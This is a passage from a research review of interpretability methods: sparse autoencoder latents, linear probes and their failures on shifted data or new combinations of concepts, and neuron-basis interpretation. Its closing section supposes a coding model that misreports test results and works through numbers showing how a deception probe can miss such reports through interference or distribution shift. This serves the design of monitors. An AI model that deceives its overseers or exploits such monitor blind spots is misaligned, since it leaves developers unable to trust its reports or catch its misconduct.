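The researchers first checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. For example, if a latent for "shovel" was missing at layer 12 when the model processed the sentence with the adjective, they applied the layer-12 SAE to the activations of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, the share of lost latents that had been active earlier was low at first, rose to about 60% in the middle layers and then fell. It was about 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in the few layers of Mistral-7B with available SAEs. In the Gemma models, these latents had usually been active on the noun itself.

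Bolik and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses many of the lost latents. This evidence is fairly weak, because information present in an earlier layer may have no effect later, and an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another layer's activations.

The second check measured each lost latent's value before the SAE applies its sparsity rule. A strongly negative value would suggest that something in the activation opposes the latent, while a value near zero suggests only that the latent's direction is weak or absent. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were negative. Most other Gemma SAEs gave similar results. In Mistral-7B, almost all of these latents were negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

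The definition of "near zero" differs between these SAEs, which may explain part of the contrast. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ, and the researchers counted values between −θ and θ as near zero. A latent with a threshold of 2 that drops from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as both lost and near zero, although its value has hardly changed. Mistral's SAEs use ReLU, which has no such threshold, so the researchers chose a fixed limit of 0.1. Since a ReLU latent is inactive only at or below zero, a lost latent had to fall between −0.1 and 0 to count as near zero.

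Bolik and colleagues then considered two explanations for the losses, the first of which is interference. SAE latents are not perpendicular to one another, so adding "yellow" could accidentally push a noun latent below its threshold. To imitate this, they added up to 2,000 random latent directions to the noun's activation and scaled their sum to the length of the original activation. In the Gemma models, directions with positive weights caused losses similar in size to those from real adjectives in the early and middle layers, but the losses did not increase with depth as they do for real adjectives. In the other three models, positive, negative and mixed weights all caused heavy losses. They conclude that interference probably contributes but cannot be the whole explanation.

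This conclusion is reasonable, but the test is crude. One adjective is unlikely to add 2,000 unrelated concepts, or to change the activation by as much as the activation's own length. The test shows that a very large random disturbance can switch off many latents, but it does not measure how much interference "yellow" causes.

The second explanation is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a more general one. All the Gemma SAEs in the study are Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct activations using only the first part of their dictionary. This encourages them to keep general latents and is known to reduce absorption. If absorption were the main cause, the Gemma SAEs should lose latents in a clearly different way from the other SAEs, but the overall pattern was similar. But none of the other models had a Matryoshka SAE, so any effect of the SAE type can't be separated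 from differences between the models. Training both types on the same model would be a better test.

Lost latents also had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, but the difference was mostly within the error bars.

### Whether the model's own representation changes

A transformer updates each word's activation using the words before it, so putting "yellow" before "shovel" can change the activation for "shovel" in several ways. The prediction assumes that it only adds a part for the colour. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". The adjective may also change what the noun suggests, since a yellow shovel is more likely than a plain one to be a beach toy. An accurate SAE would have to reflect such changes.

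Two results fit this explanation. The loss is smallest in the early layers, where the activation depends more on the word itself, and larger in later layers, where the activation contains more context. The first adjective, which separates the noun from the article, also usually causes the largest loss. But an SAE that reacted erratically to small changes in the activation could produce a similar pattern.

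A linear probe could help to distinguish the two. If a probe for "tool", fitted on bare nouns, still worked on "yellow shovel" while the SAE's "tool" latent switched off, the model would have kept the concept and the SAE would have missed it. It would also be useful to know how many latents switch off when only the words around the description change, as from "This is a shovel" to "Here is a shovel". Without this baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 20% to 60% is due to the adjective's meaning.

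Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the sets of active latents follow the model's representation more closely than they follow human concepts. The researchers measured the similarity of two words by how many active latents they shared, then used it to group words such as "hawk" and "penguin". They scored how well the groups matched human categories such as birds, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the smallest Gemma model, the main SAE scored 0.42, while grouping words by the similarity of their raw activations scored 0.47. Some SAEs on larger Gemma models did slightly better than the raw activations, but most SAEs did worse.

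Neither measure matched people's judgements of how typical an item is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. But the rankings from shared latents correlated with those from the raw activations at the same layer. So when latents don't match human intuition, the mismatch may come from how the model represents the words rather than from the SAE.

### Latents made of other latents

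The shovel test treats each latent as one item on the list, but a latent may itself combine several concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had to reconstruct each latent's direction from a few of its 2,304 meta-latents, and it used about four on average.

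The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To test whether such decompositions make sense more generally, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five options. It was correct for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a single clue, such as sport for the "rugby" latent, would often be enough.

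The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise that figure, but very unlikely to 55%, so the latents share a lot of structure.

The remaining 45% matters because a latent for Einstein needs more than the sum of these properties to distinguish him from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. In this respect "Einstein" is more like "hot dog" than "blue square", and a good dictionary might well give him a latent of his own. The decomposition shows that the "Einstein" latent resembles several others, but not that it is only a combination of them. Someone looking for scientists needs the "scientist" latent to be active on Einstein too. If it is not, the SAE has the absorption problem described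 earlier.

Leask and colleagues also compared GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they must contain information that it lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other latents mostly duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Some of these were similar to several of its latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would be to latents for "blue" and "square".

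The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately sums of latents that a smaller SAE learns on its own.

These results do not show that every large SAE must learn combinations. The GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every size, even though the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist across SAE sizes, and attributed most splitting to this kind of tight sparsity.

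*PolySAE* (2026) uses the word "Starbucks" to illustrate a dilemma for any SAE that only adds up its latents. If the company has its own latent, the connection to "star" is lost. If the SAE uses separate latents for "star" and "coffee", it cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds interaction terms to the decoder, so that two latents can contribute something together that neither contributes alone. This could let an SAE keep reusable parts and still represent what is special about a combination. But the decoder might not learn a useful interaction term for a pair that never occurred in training.

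### Latents that have to be read together

Some latents have a clear meaning only in combination with others. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B that were active on the same tokens more often than expected by chance. Most latents were independent of one another, but a small share formed clusters.

One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active in all such phrases, and others are active in particular phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, the text typically contains a phrase such as "most of". The phrase is more likely to be "many of" if the "some of" latent is stronger, and "almost all of" if the "all of" latent is stronger. Identifying the amount therefore requires knowing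 the latents' relative strengths as well as which ones are active.

Another cluster is closer to a combination of independent parts. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, seven latents stand for the days of the week. An eighth, which looks like a second latent for Tuesday, becomes active with any of the seven when the day's name has no space in front of it. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without that space, so the eight latents can represent 14 combinations of day and spacing. Clarke and colleagues found similar pairs of parts for British and American spellings and for words ending in "-ist" and "-ism".

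In this case the SAE learned reusable parts, although the eighth latent's role is not clear from its strongest examples. The experiment does not show whether the code would work for a new combination, such as a day without a space when that day appeared only with a space in the SAE's training data.

Clusters became smaller and less common as the SAEs got wider. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that more of the latents have their own meaning. A less reassuring explanation is that a wider SAE replaces two cooperating latents with one composite latent. A change in sparsity had a similar effect. When a Gemma SAE had about 22 active latents per token instead of 80, the cluster for "of" separated the phrases into more distinct categories, which the researchers interpret as a less compositional code. They found their examples by searching for clusters that made sense,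 so the examples do not show how common such codes are.

An SAE that reuses latents across concepts can also score lower if the test expects one latent per concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of birds with a yellow head, a yellow crown or a yellow throat. An SAE could represent these with one latent for "yellow" and others for the body parts. A test that matches each attribute to a single latent cannot detect such combinations, and would favour an SAE with a separate latent for "yellow head".

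### Probes and latents on shifted data

Another way to evaluate latents is to train a classifier on them and compare it with an ordinary linear probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from finding a phrase in a sentence to judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

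The researchers tested whether making SAE probes available alongside the five baselines would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average test AUC. It also didn't help on average when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes had no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison. On almost every task, SAE probes improved as they used more latents, so a single latent seldom captured everything relevant to the label.

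They then tested both kinds of probe on eight of the tasks, using data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally held up better than the SAE probe. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them. It activated on the English phrase but not at all on the French one.

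To test whether irrelevant latents caused the poor performance on the shifted data, the researchers had a language model rank the eight main latents by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on that data by only 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task about questions and answers, and did not work on a third task. The main cause was therefore that even the relevant latents were too narrow.

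The "living room" latent detects the English phrase almost perfectly, which is all the training task required, so its failure on French sentences is not obviously a mistake. The failure still shows that the latent does not represent the phrase's meaning independently of language, even though its label might suggest otherwise.

A latent can also be accurate on familiar data because it relies on a shortcut. One latent distinguished human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI-written texts in the data set ended with a full stop more often. Logistic regression on the raw activations also relied on punctuation, so this problem is not specific to SAEs.

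Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied an abstract concept in Gemma 2, whether a question is answerable. They fitted linear probes and single-latent probes on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a data set of passages with questions about them. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%.

They then tested the probes on four other kinds of question:

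- In IDK, the questions are similar to those in SQuAD but come from a different data set.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- The equation task asks for the result of a calculation, in which one variable may have no value.
- The celebrity task asks for the age of a person, who may be a well-known actor or have a made-up name.

At the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, and some did well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe's results on the new data sets varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on. Training on BoolQ instead often made transfer much worse.

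Each data set had a latent with accuracy above 80%, but it was usually not one of those selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other data sets. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard way of selecting latents can fail even when suitable ones exist. Alternatively, the data sets may test different concepts. A missing variable, a passage without the answer and an unknown person all make a question unanswerable, but a model may not represent them the same way.

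Probes for grammaticality seem to transfer better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fitted linear probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. Most of the success remained when the researchers excluded tests on the phenomenon used to fit each probe. Accuracy within a phenomenon was still higher, by an average of about 14% at the critical part of the sentence and 7% at its end.

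These tests changed quite different things:

| Task | Change between training and test | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Living room" and two other phrases | English sentences became translations | Language |
| Sex, nationality or profession of historical figures | Altered names, or cartoon characters | Wording or the people named |
| Grammaticality and logical entailment | More extreme versions of the tasks | Kind of example |
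| Answerability, reworded | Five new versions of the instructions | Wording |
| Answerability, other data sets | New kinds of question | Topic, format and reason for being unanswerable |
| Grammaticality across phenomena | New grammatical phenomenon | Kind of error |

Rewording the instructions had little effect on either the latents or the linear probe for answerability. The larger drops occurred with a new language or kind of question, but none of these tests used a new combination of concepts that had each appeared in training. The translation test comes closest because it puts a known phrase into a new language. However, the probe's training data contained no French, so it may have failed because of French in general rather than the combination of French with living rooms.

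### Withholding combinations in text

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark of this kind for natural text, and there still does not seem to be one, but the "living room" task could become a proper test with different training data. Researchers would train on English sentences about living rooms and kitchens and French sentences about kitchens, withholding only French sentences about living rooms. Both languages and both rooms would then be familiar. The labels should refer to the room rather than the English phrase, so that a correct answer in French counts as the same concept. If a probe or a group of latents selected on these data failed on the withheld sentences but worked on French sentences about kitchens, unfamiliar French could no longer explain the failure.

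This would test how well a researcher can select latents from a finished SAE, which may have been trained on many French sentences about living rooms. To test whether the SAE's dictionary and encoder can handle a new combination, the researcher would also have to remove those sentences from the SAE's training text. That is hard for a public SAE but feasible for a smaller one trained from scratch. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, for example, were trained on 300 million tokens of public web text, which a researcher could search for the phrases to withhold.

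## What a failure shows about the tool as an explanation of the model

If a linear probe for "red" misses red triangles, the probe may be poor, or the network may represent red triangles differently from other red things. In the second case, the miss reflects how the network works. The error looks the same in both cases, so finding the cause takes further checks.

### Checks that separate the causes

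At least five causes can produce this error:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The layer lacks the information | Fit a linear and a nonlinear readout to all combinations, including red triangles | Neither readout can tell new red triangles from blue ones |
| The information is there but not linearly readable | Fit the same two readouts | Only the nonlinear readout can |
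| The probe's training data had too few combinations | Refit the linear probe on more combinations, but still withhold red triangles | The probe now recognises red triangles |
| The SAE's dictionary is wrong | Search for the best code with the old dictionary, then with a new one | Only the new dictionary helps |
| The model's concept differs from the experimenter's | Try other labels, then change the activation along the direction found | Another label is linearly readable, and the network's output follows the change |

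A failure can have several causes at once. If a probe recognises red triangles only after training on them, the layer may have one unit for each coloured shape, like the pair-coded network described earlier, and none for "red". The experimenter was then also looking for a concept that the layer does not represent separately.

If the network itself treats red triangles as blue, a readout that matches the network should make the same mistake.

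Some of these failures have a known cause. In the synthetic experiments, swapping encoders and dictionaries showed that most of the SAEs had learned poor directions. In the Othello network, linear probes worked once the labels were changed from "black" to "mine". The cause is still unknown for the noun latents that switch off after an adjective, because the study did not compare them with a linear probe on the same activations.

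The table's first check is the least conclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. A failed nonlinear readout is stronger evidence of absence, but the readout may have needed more data or a different design. Success is ambiguous too, because a flexible enough readout can recover any property computable from the input, even one the network never computes.

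### Decoding without use

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag.

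A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate. The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its accuracy on the control task to 80.6% but hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

The control task can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was wider on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's advantage may come from making individual words easier to identify.

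However, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when a network with random weights replaced the trained one.

Testing a probe on withheld combinations similarly protects against memorisation, since the probe cannot have memorised the answer for a combination it never saw. But neither test shows that the network uses the information.

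To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers usually remove the probe's direction, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often deletes much less information than they assume. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the network uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the layer still contains y. If it uses the second copy, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not need y.

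Jiang found the same problem in small networks trained to count nested brackets or to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After the deletion, a refitted probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked, including the bracket task, where the deletion reduced the network's accuracy by almost a third.

A better test is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task this way, but less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. The method can still miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. It also has to be tested on the combination in question, because an experiment on red circles does not show that the network uses the same direction for red triangles.

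### Fitting the data without giving the mechanism

Many descriptions can match a network on the same data. In the three-concept example, every score of the form z₁ − c·z₃ with c above −0.5 fitted the training pairs when each concept had its own dimension. These scores disagree only when concepts 1 and 3 occur together. A description that matches the network on familiar inputs but not on a new combination has captured a pattern in the data rather than how the network produces its output.

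This argument applies only to claims about mechanism. A probe's accuracy shows what someone can read from the activations. A researcher who adds that the network uses the probe's direction is making a claim about mechanism.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a mismatch can arise. The study trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer has to find the last unmatched opening bracket. It does this by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the key).

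The researchers simplified the queries and keys, either by keeping only their main directions or by replacing each vector with the nearest of several cluster centres. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings. They then ran the network with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with the original network's.

The simplified network, with only four dimensions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings that put different bracket types into patterns of opening and closing brackets from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Matching the original on one kind of new combination therefore did not guarantee matching it on another.

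The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. In this respect they resemble a probe that relies on whatever separates its training examples.

A simplified description can also perform the task better than the network it describes. In another version, the second layer attended only to the earlier position with the highest attention score. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was about 75% accurate, and this version was slightly better. Anyone relying on this version would have overestimated the network's accuracy. The researchers did not fit this simplification to any data, so a wider sample could not have corrected the error.

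The results were more mixed for larger transformers trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but equally well on Java code with deeper nesting. The largest gap was for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. When the researchers simplified one head, agreement with the original fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

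Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplifications to more varied data might help in some cases. It would not help if the network represents an important feature only weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. SAEs could also miss a weakly represented concept, because leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error.

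Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. Early research on the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with bars could have revealed what they do.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result in brain imaging, where standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because many comparisons were run without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

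Searching for the best latent can turn up one that scores well only by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents whose values have nothing to do with a concept, and a researcher scores each one on 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. The best latent would have an AUC of about 0.73 by chance alone. Testing it on new examples would reveal this, and so would testing it on a withheld combination.

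### Tools that need not explain everything

SAEs can be useful even if they do not fully explain a model. *Position* argues that most disappointing results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting it in a text or steering a model towards it. An SAE has no natural advantage on these tasks because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. The successes come from finding concepts that nobody had specified.

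For example, researchers wanted to know which properties of a news headline attract readers. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked out latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They could then label headlines for each described concept and test the concept directly, without the latent. If the latent had missed some of the relevant headlines, the labels would show this, whereas a detector built on the latent would itself miss them.

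Composite latents also cause fewer problems in this kind of work. Suppose readers like surprising headlines, but the SAE only has a latent for surprising news about celebrities. The researcher's first hypothesis will be too narrow, but they can correct it by labeling all headlines for surprise. Labeling cannot reveal a concept that no latent suggested, so discovery with an SAE can produce sound findings but still miss some concepts.

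A complete list of a network's features may not exist. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, accepts that many features are directions. But *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions whether a network represents essentially everything it computes as directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. If it did, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation, and safety researchers could check the entries one by one.

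One of Smith's objections is that a very wide SAE may learn composite latents, one for each of nine coloured shapes, instead of separate latents for three colours and three shapes. This is like a number system that gives every number its own name. Such a set of latents can become more precise without explaining how the network uses any of them.

Smith also argues that some variables may have no meaning outside the program, such as a counter for how many times a loop has run. A system can also contain knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a search through many future positions, with no internal variable that represents the reason, so no probe or latent could find one.

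These arguments show what is possible but not how common it is. Peng and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a wider SAE should recover the parts instead of the nine combinations. One reader of the essay pointed out that current methods cannot distinguish a network whose features are not directions from one whose features are directions that people cannot interpret. Smith concludes only that finding features can prove that a network represents something worrying, but failing to find any does not rule that out.

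### Studying neurons directly

Late in 2026, several researchers proposed interpreting the network's own neurons, the hidden units in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), instead of a learned dictionary. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, applies a nonlinearity, and adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to the result. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

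Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they took as a sign of superposition. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that a neuron can do this without superposition, for instance when concept directions are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, though the figure depends on how much weak activity counts and how "one job" is defined.

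*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. After a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

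In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, though the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

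Sparsity looks less impressive in larger models when measured by the number of neurons needed per token instead of the share. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' figure also left out the neurons in their model that process every token. Including them raises the share kept under the same rule from about 8% to about 18%.

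None of the headline results comes from a test on unseen combinations. Tigges and colleagues evaluated their descriptions by detecting a neuron's activity, classifying its different roles, simulating its activity and writing texts that activate it. Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains near misses. If a neuron is described as responding to red circles, testing it on red triangles and blue circles would be more informative. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure measures how often one neuron adds two concepts, not whether its description holds when familiar concepts are combined in a new input.

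A neuron is part of the network, so it has no dictionary or encoder that could fail on a new combination. But its description still comes from examples. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A description based only on the first two would have missed "do it yourself".

Shone and Dunlap also read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool fitted to data. It estimates how changing an intermediate activation would affect the words the model produces, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy estimates from some positions corrupt this average. An average over ordinary text could also be misleading for an unusual combination. For example, Dawlah and colleagues found that a readout built from similar word directions could not distinguish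 who did what to whom.

Even if every neuron had a single function, the activations could still be in superposition, because neurons in many layers add their outputs to the same vector. The limits on linear probes would therefore still apply.

Replying to the research from Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges both work, testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability research set out partly to explain and predict unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text meet only the easier part of that standard.

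### What a silent deception monitor means

The question has become more practical as AI developers look for ways to monitor models' internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely towards immediate safety uses. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful for catching problems.

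Suppose a developer trains a linear probe to detect deception, using honest and deceptive replies from customer-service chats and negotiations. The developer then uses the probe for a month to monitor a model that writes software and might misreport test results, and the probe raises no alarms. The model's training data included both deception and software, but the probe's training data had no examples that combined them.

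The absence of an alarm is less reassuring the more deceptive reports the probe misses in the new setting. Suppose 2% of reports are deceptive, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive reports and 1% of honest ones. A report that raises no alarm then has about a 0.2% chance of being deceptive. If the probe flags only 20% of deceptive reports about software, and still flags 1% of honest ones, the chance is about 1.6%. If it flags deceptive and honest reports equally often, the chance remains 2%. The developer measured the 90% rate on chats and negotiations, so that figure does not show which of these cases applies to software reports.

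The probe might miss deception for several of the reasons in the table. The model may represent a misleading test report differently from a lie to a customer, or the probe may have learned to detect sales talk. The model's concept of deception may also exclude leaving out a failed test, even if the developer's includes it. If the monitor is an SAE latent, it may represent "lying to a customer" and stay inactive for other lies.

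Simple interference can also stop a probe from raising an alarm even when its scores still separate deceptive text from honest text. Suppose the "deception" direction is (1, 0), the "software" direction is (−0.6, 0.8), and the chat setting adds nothing to the score. The probe's score is the first coordinate, and it raises an alarm above 0.5. A deceptive chat scores 1 and an honest one 0. A deceptive software report scores 0.4 and an honest one −0.6. Deceptive software reports still score higher than honest ones, but they all fall below the alarm threshold.

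Honest reports alone could reveal this problem, because they score 0.6 lower than honest chats. Lowering the threshold for software from 0.5 to −0.1 would fix it if deception adds as much to the score in software reports as in chats. If it adds only 0.3, deceptive reports score −0.3 and the probe still misses them. The vision models described earlier give some reason for caution, since the effect of one property on their activations often depended on the others.

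Adding honest software reports to the training data could make the probe worse if the developer has no deceptive ones to add as well. The probe may learn to treat software as a sign of honesty, just as the probe for "red" learned to treat stripes as evidence against red.

False alarms are also easier to catch than missed deception. A person can read a flagged report and dismiss it, but nobody may ever look at the reports that the probe passed. A monitor may still be worth using if it catches some deception that would otherwise go unnoticed, as long as the developer does not treat the absence of an alarm as proof of honesty.

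To learn what it means when the probe does not fire, the developer needs known cases of deception in software reports. The developer could get some by instructing the model to misreport its test results. If the probe catches all of 30 such cases, its true miss rate for cases like these could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The model may also represent instructed deception differently from unprompted deception, so the probe's results on the first may not apply to the second.
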